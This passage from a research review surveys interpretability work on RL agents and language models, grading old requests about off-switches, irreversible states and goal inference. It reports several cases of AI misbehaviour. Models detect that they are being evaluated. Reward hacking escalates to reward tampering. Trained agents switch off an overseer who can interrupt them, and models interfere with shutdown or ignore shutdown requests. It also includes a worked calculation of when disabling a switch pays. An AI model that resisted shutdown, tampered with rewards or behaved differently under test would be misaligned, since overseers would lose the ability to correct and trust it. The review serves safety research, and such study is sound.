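Other findings are more encouraging. In some studies, models trained to disclose hidden objectives did so with high accuracy. Barez and colleagues also cite a 2026 study that suggests explanations may be more faithful when a task can't be done well without reasoning. This is plausible, because the model's answer would then depend on the steps it writes out.

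A model's written reasoning can help a supervisor look for signs of trouble even if it is incomplete. "Monitorability" refers to how well people or other systems can detect such signs. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Lower monitorability makes written reasoning less useful for supervision, but it doesn't by itself show that the reasoning is less faithful, since a text can be accurate and still leave out what a supervisor needs.

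Barez and colleagues recommend testing a model's explanations against independent evidence. If an explanation cites a piece of information as the reason for a choice, changing that information should change the choice. They also suggest asking the same question in different words and comparing the answers with results from probes and other tools for examining the network's internals. They consider self-reports useful for suggesting hypotheses but too weak to establish that a model has no hidden objective.

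### The turn to "pragmatic" interpretability

Researchers disagree about how much of a network they need to understand. Barez and colleagues contrast "ambitious" interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer a model completely, with "pragmatic" interpretability, which starts from a safety problem and uses whatever method helps.

Nanda's team has moved from the first approach to the second, partly because of a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's evaluations, but it was also unusually good at detecting when it was being evaluated. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on prompts about being in a test with those on prompts about talking to a real user. They then subtracted the difference, which made the model less likely to treat the situation as a test, so that they could evaluate it properly. The method is much like the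 "cheese vector" in the maze study. Nanda points out that attempts at near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to this result.

The other reason was his team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which it spent most of 2024 studying. At first, the researchers tried to make the autoencoders better at reconstructing a model's activations, and Nanda thinks they learned little. They learned more when they compared methods on practical tasks. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. When researchers already knew the concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler methods such as linear probes and steering worked better. This agrees with the web study, where a probe was far more useful than an autoencoder, although that autoencoder was trained on text instead of agents' behaviour.

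Nanda's team now chooses proxy tasks that researchers can measure on today's models and that resemble a problem they expect in future ones. Nanda still wants room for curiosity, and mentions that his team has been reading transcripts from the RL training of Google's Gemini 3 model. But he recommends checking after about two weeks whether such exploration has led to anything testable.

One of Nanda's proposals is close to the original question of why an agent acted as it did. Suppose a model writes code with a serious security flaw for a system that monitors AI. He thinks developers will respond properly only if someone can make a rigorous case for whether the flaw was deliberate or a mistake. Barez and colleagues describe a related exercise from 2025, in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked teams who didn't know the goal to find it. The researchers knew the right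 answer, so they could compare the teams' methods, a check missing from most attempts to infer an agent's goal.

Supporters of the ambitious approach reply that partial understanding can't rule out a hidden fault. In the web study, for example, steering worked well until the researchers changed the format of a list. With a better account of the mechanism, they might have foreseen the failure. But complete accounts of large models require a great deal of resources, and Barez and colleagues report that current tools are far from producing them.

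Some researchers study the training process instead of the finished model. This matters for RL because reward hacking arises mainly late in training. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models that had learned to exploit simple flaws in a reward went on to worse behaviour, including tampering with the reward itself. In other work, researchers could sometimes detect misalignment from internal features before behavioural tests showed it. The 2026 survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* describes early attempts to use a model's internals to improve RL algorithms, for example by adjusting rewards based on the model's attention patterns.

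Interpretability tools for agents still need work. Aghzal and colleagues call for sparse autoencoders trained on records of agents' behaviour, and for methods that detect when an agent commits to a plan of several steps. They also want benchmarks in which the cause of each failure is known in advance, because in their own study nothing indicated which part of the input the agent had relied on.

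## Which of the 2017 requests have no published answer

Eight of the ten requests from 2016 and 2017 concern RL agents or the inference of rewards. Researchers have answered one of these for particular agents and partly answered four. Searches found no published answer to two others, one on how an agent represents its off-switch and the other on how it represents irreversible states.

A request counts as answered if researchers have carried it out for at least one agent and tested the result, and as partly answered if they have covered only part of it. Four searches were for a study of off-switch representations, two were for a study of irreversible or unsafe states, and one was for a case in which researchers predicted an agent's failure from its internals. The other grades are based on the research already described. Requests 1 and 10 have no grade because no search covered them and none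 of that research addresses them directly.

Two recent works on language models come closest to answering the requests about off-switches and about agents' explanations of their own bad behaviour. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, Davaripour (2026) tried to change a small model's answers to questions about being shut down. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests whether agents stop working when told to.

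| Request | Grade | Closest work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Train agents whose goals are easy to infer from their actions | No grade | Not searched |
| 2. Analyse and report on learned policies | Partly answered | The 250 or so papers reviewed by Saulières |
| 3. Separate deep values from means and incidental features | Partly answered | Mahmud and colleagues |
| 4. Find out what strategies game-playing agents have learned | Partly answered | Bush and colleagues and other Sokoban studies |
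| 5. Find out whether an agent represents its off-switch and uses that representation | Not found | Davaripour |
| 6. Identify representations of irreversible states | Not found | Taufeeque and colleagues |
| 7. Find out whether features peculiar to training, or signs of danger, influence decisions | Answered for some agents | Delfosse and colleagues; the 2020 CoinRun study |
| 8. See how an agent explains its own bad behaviour | Partly answered | *ShutdownMod* |
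| 9. Understand complicated machine learning systems | Partly answered | The work surveyed by Barez and colleagues |
| 10. Use explanation to hold creators accountable | No grade | Not searched |

### Deep values and stated reasons

Mallah wanted to know which of a person's inferred goals are deep values. Krakovna's 2017 conference report for the Future of Life Institute described repeated inverse RL, a promising approach by Amin and colleagues. They split the reward in each task into a task-specific part given to the agent and a hidden part that is the same in every task. Watching someone do several tasks then helps to identify the hidden part. For example, someone who drives to work every day may value driving, but if they take the train whenever it's faster, driving was probably just a way to get there.

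Amin and colleagues proved a limit on how many mistakes the agent makes if it can choose the tasks, but there is no such limit if it can't. Even with well-chosen tasks, the method finds what stays constant across them, which need not be a deep value. For example, a person could appear to value money for its own sake because it is useful for almost any task.

*ShutdownMod* provides evidence on how agents explain themselves. It inserts a request to shut down into a recording of an agent at work and tests whether the agent stops. The agent can verify the request by checking a digital signature, which matters because ignoring a forged request is correct behaviour. Agents that carried on gave reasons such as wanting to finish the task or doubting that the request was authorised.

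These reasons may not be the real ones. Researchers could test the second by comparing how the agent responds to requests it has verified and requests it couldn't verify. If doubt about the sender was the real reason, a valid signature should make the agent stop.

### Looking for an off-switch inside an agent

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), published a month before Krakovna's talk, includes a suitable test environment. It is a small grid in which the agent has to pass through a narrow corridor where it may be switched off.

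An incentive to disable an off-switch is easy to add to the five-cell corridor. Suppose the agent in cell 4 has a 50% chance of being switched off if it walks to the left end. Walking left is then worth about 0.41, and taking the nearby reward on the right is worth 0.5. If the agent could disable the switch in one step and then walk left safely, doing so would be worth 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73, so it would disable the switch first. With these rewards, disabling the switch is the best choice whenever the chance of being switched off is above 10%.

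Trained agents respond to this kind of incentive. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a simulated "child" earns its own reward and a further reward, for care, when it responds to requests from a "mother" who can interrupt it. The child can also switch her off. By the paper's calculation, the child does better in the training environment by keeping her only if the reward for care is at least 0.82 times its own reward. When the child's own reward was high, all five agents trained in each version with stopping frequently switched her off. In the versions with correction, the probability of switching her off rounded to zero.

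This experiment measured the agents' behavior, but Krakovna had asked about their internal representations. The difference matters most for an agent that has not yet had a reason to touch its switch.

Davaripour's study does use a language model's activations. He gave Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has about 0.8 billion parameters, short scenarios with two possible answers, one accepting a shutdown ("STOP") and one leaving the process running ("KEEP"). A classifier read activations from three layers and detected 75% of the shutdown scenarios in the held-out test set. When it raised an alarm and the model preferred KEEP, the system changed the activations h in one of those three layers:

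h′ = h + a ‖h‖ v

Here v is the direction that most increases the model's preference for KEEP over STOP, averaged over training scenarios. The strength a is negative, to push the model towards STOP. The system tried five strengths and kept the smallest that changed the answer without making both answers much less likely.

The learned direction changed the model's answer in only two of the 96 held-out shutdown scenarios, and each time only when the answers appeared in one of the two orders. It didn't change any answers to questions on other subjects. Davaripour points out that one would have to try other directions the same number of times to find out whether the learned direction helped.

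Krakovna's question would remain open even if the effect had been much larger. The classifier detects whether a text is about shutdown, not whether an agent represents a switch that could end its own activity. The direction v comes from the difference between the two answers, so steering along it could change the answer without affecting any concept of shutdown. The model also never had to act on its answers.

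Other recent work on shutdown examines the behaviour of language models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. DeepMind's interpretability team later told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. This suggests that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance, but it doesn't show whether the models represent shutdown as something to avoid. A model could have such a representation and still follow a clear instruction.

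### The experiment that would answer the question

Researchers already have the methods for a proper test. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) studies RL agents in tasks governed by a hidden machine with a few possible states. A probe tries to read the machine's current state from the agent's activations, and its score is

recovery = (accuracy − m) / (1 − m)

where m is the accuracy of always guessing the commonest state. If the commonest state occurs 60% of the time and the probe is right 90% of the time, recovery is 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. The activations are then edited to represent a different state, to find out whether the agent's action changes as the machine's rules predict. An edit of the same size in a random direction serves as a control.

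An off-switch that is either working or disabled is a simple machine of this kind. A researcher could train an agent on many layouts with the switch in different places, then edit its activations so that a working switch appeared disabled. If an agent that had been about to disable the switch walked past it after the edit, the representation would be affecting its decision. The probe would have to read whether the switch can still stop the agent rather than just where it is, because any network that processes the picture may represent the switch's location.

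*Experiment Idea: RL Agents Evading Learned Shutdownability*, written by a participant in a winter 2022 research programme, proposes a similar experiment. An agent learns to stop whenever it hears an alarm. Before it has any goals, it also learns that earplugs would stop it from hearing the alarm. It has no access to earplugs while it learns to pursue rewards. The experiment would test whether the agent puts them in when they become available again. An agent without a goal serves as a comparison, since it would gain nothing from earplugs.

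The proposal includes editing the agent's internal representations so that the agent is wrong about its surroundings, and measuring the effect on its actions and expected rewards. The author didn't intend to carry out the work and asked for collaborators. The searches found no published version of the experiment.

### Irreversible states

The best evidence that an agent represents irreversible states is still indirect. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried to redirect boxes in Sokoban, their attempts tended to fail if they would have left a box stuck. They did not find the part of the network responsible for this.

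The closest result from the two searches was *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025). It combines an analysis of which neurons are active together with model checking, which calculates the probability that a policy reaches a given outcome. In one experiment, an agent drives a taxi and must finish two jobs. The most important inputs were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs completed. When the researchers cut the connections from these inputs, the probability of finishing both jobs fell to 0.25, as if the agent were choosing one of the four destinations at random.

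This is a good test of which inputs the policy needs. But the agent receives the destination as an input, whereas it would have to infer that it is "stuck". Fuel was among the most important inputs for the first job, but a network can use the fuel level without representing what it means to be stranded.

*When to Ask for Help* (2022) deals with irreversible states directly, using a separate classifier. People label some of the states an agent visits as reversible or irreversible, and the classifier learns to label the rest. The agent loses reward for entering states the classifier labels irreversible and asks for help when it is stuck. This may make training safer, but it doesn't show whether an agent would learn the concept of irreversibility without the classifier.

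*Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (2022) comes closer to the kind of intervention Krakovna asked for. In a simulated road junction, people prevented collisions by using probes to insert information into the activations of cars that couldn't directly observe one another. This shows that such edits can make agents safer, though a collision at a junction is a specific danger and people gave the cars the missing information.

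Sokoban would suit a fuller test because a computer can check whether a small level is still solvable, which provides the correct answers for a probe. Researchers could then make a harmless push look to the agent as if it would make the level unsolvable, and see whether the agent chose another route.

### Predicting a failure before it happens

None of the ten requests is explicitly for a prediction, but Krakovna hoped that understanding an agent would help people check whether its safe behaviour carries over to new situations. Prediction is particularly useful for goal misgeneralisation because, as *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) notes, an agent with this problem appears fully capable until its faults emerge in use. Langosco and colleagues looked inside their CoinRun agent only after it had run past the coin.

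*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), found in a search for a prediction made in advance, trains decision trees as policies with a method called SYMPOL. One tree learned to reach a goal in a grid containing lava. Reading the tree showed that it solved this particular grid but had not learned to find the goal in general. Tests with the goal and lava in new places confirmed this, and a tree trained on varied grids solved these new layouts.

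The prediction was correct but easy to make, because the agent had seen only one layout. The paper calls the failure goal misgeneralisation, but by Langosco and colleagues' definition it looks more like a failure of capability, because the agent got stuck instead of competently pursuing the wrong goal.

Researchers have made harder predictions of this kind for readable policies and reward models. Delfosse and colleagues suspected from the Pong tree that agents would fail without a visible opponent, and Michaud and colleagues correctly predicted how their reward network would respond to edited images. The search found no case in which someone examined the internals of an RL agent's policy network, predicted that the agent would pursue the wrong goal, and then confirmed the prediction.

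Researchers could also watch for warning signs during training. Bush and colleagues found that their Sokoban agent's internal plans emerged at about the same time as its planning-like behaviour. If dangerous abilities develop the same way, looking inside the network would confirm them but might give little advance warning.

### Large game agents, robots and groups of agents

No search covered AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft agent, or OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, so it is unclear whether anyone has published an analysis of their internals. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) describes "more extensive efforts" to interpret chess programs such as AlphaZero and Stockfish, but mentions AlphaStar only as an example of how to train several agents together. This is weak evidence that no such analysis exists,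 because the paper is short, argues for a research direction and doesn't claim to list all published work.

They call interpretability "anecdotal" in research on deep RL with several agents. The work they cite includes readable imitations of policies, measures of how much agents' behaviour differs, and Shapley values, which divide a team's reward among its members. An agent's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the reward across every order in which the members could join the team. For example, if agent A would earn 2 alone, B would earn 4 alone and both would earn 10 together, A adds 2 if it joins first and 6 if it joins second. A's share is the average of these, 4, and B's is 6.

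Shapley values show how much an agent contributes, but not why it acted as it did or what it represents about other agents. Poupart and colleagues suggest using probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders to find out, for instance, what agents' learned messages mean, but these are mostly proposals for future work.

Groups of agents also complicate the question about off-switches. Krakovna's conference report for the Future of Life Institute describes work by El Mhamdi and colleagues on agents that are individually indifferent to being interrupted. A self-driving car of this kind may still learn to prevent the car in front from being interrupted, because a stopped car would block its way. A researcher who looked only for each car's representation of its own switch would miss this.

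Häon and colleagues describe their study as the first to apply mechanistic interpretability methods developed for language models to large robotics models. They found relatively little earlier work on interpreting neural networks in robotics. One earlier study linked a small policy to logical rules. Häon and colleagues trained their model on 75 recordings of one task and 120 of another, then ran their test on a robot arm in a laboratory. The test provides little evidence about robots working in factories or homes, and no search was done for internal analyses of controllers in everyday use.

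### What a failed search can show

Searches can miss published work. If each search had a 60% chance of finding a relevant paper, one search would miss it 40% of the time, and four independent searches would all miss it less than 3% of the time. But searches for the same idea aren't independent, because they tend to use similar words. The conclusion about off-switches is therefore firmer than the one about predicting failures, but by less than in this example.

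Different names for the same subject make this worse. Mallah's catalogue for the Future of Life Institute discusses shutdown under "corrigibility" and "interruptability". Later authors write about "shutdownability", "shutdown resistance" and "self-preservation". A robotics paper on making an agent's goals easy to infer might call the agent's movements "legible" and never mention transparency. A paper on a particular game may also include a study of an irreversible state without using the word "irreversible".

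Companies may have done relevant work and kept it private. Other researchers may have tried an experiment, found nothing and not published it. Published failures often appear in papers with a more positive main result. Taufeeque and colleagues, for instance, report that most of the probes they tried in Sokoban had little causal effect, but their paper is better known for the probe that worked. A group whose only result was an off-switch probe with no effect would have less reason to publish.

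"Not found" therefore means that an answer is not easy to find. If a well-known study had shown that an RL agent represents its off-switch and acts on it, recent papers on shutdown would probably cite it. Davaripour reviews earlier work on shutdown, from theory to tests of language models that act to preserve another model, and mentions no such study.

### Why the gaps remain

A shortage of data is the best-supported explanation, at least in robotics. Häon and colleagues say that recordings of robots are expensive to collect and that public collections are small compared with those for language. This influenced their decision to interpret individual neurons rather than use sparse autoencoders, which need a lot of data.

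There is also some evidence that researchers turned to language models. Most of the recent work on shutdown that the searches found is about them. Interpretability tools have also developed towards language models, and Barez and colleagues list extending methods beyond transformers, the type of network language models use, among the field's open problems. A person commenting on the earplug experiment thought that the interpretability part would be harder for a beginner than the training, and that the available tutorials and software might be only for transformers. This is one person's impression, but it comes from a discussion of how to do this kind of work. None of this shows that researchers would have studied game agents if language models had been less interesting.

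Poupart and colleagues give another reason for the gap in multi-agent research. Most work on interpreting agents has focused on readable designs, which they think are too rigid for large systems with several agents. Readable policies have been difficult to produce for simulated robots, which supports part of this argument. They also say researchers lack reliable ways to evaluate explanations, because the correct explanation is usually unknown.

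Unreleased weights may explain some gaps in research on the largest agents, since nobody outside a company can examine a network they can't obtain. The searches produced no direct evidence that this stopped anyone. Access does seem to help, because Mini and colleagues chose their maze agent from those that Langosco and colleagues had already trained. For smaller agents, a shortage of shared networks is more an inconvenience than a barrier, since researchers can train their own, as the Sokoban researchers did.

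The question about off-switches has long gone unanswered, although the gridworld is small and anyone can train an agent on it. One technical difficulty may be that a researcher would probably need many varied grids with off-switches, because the 2020 CoinRun study found networks much harder to interpret when they had trained on few levels. Making those grids would take some work, but much less than training the networks that researchers have since analyzed.
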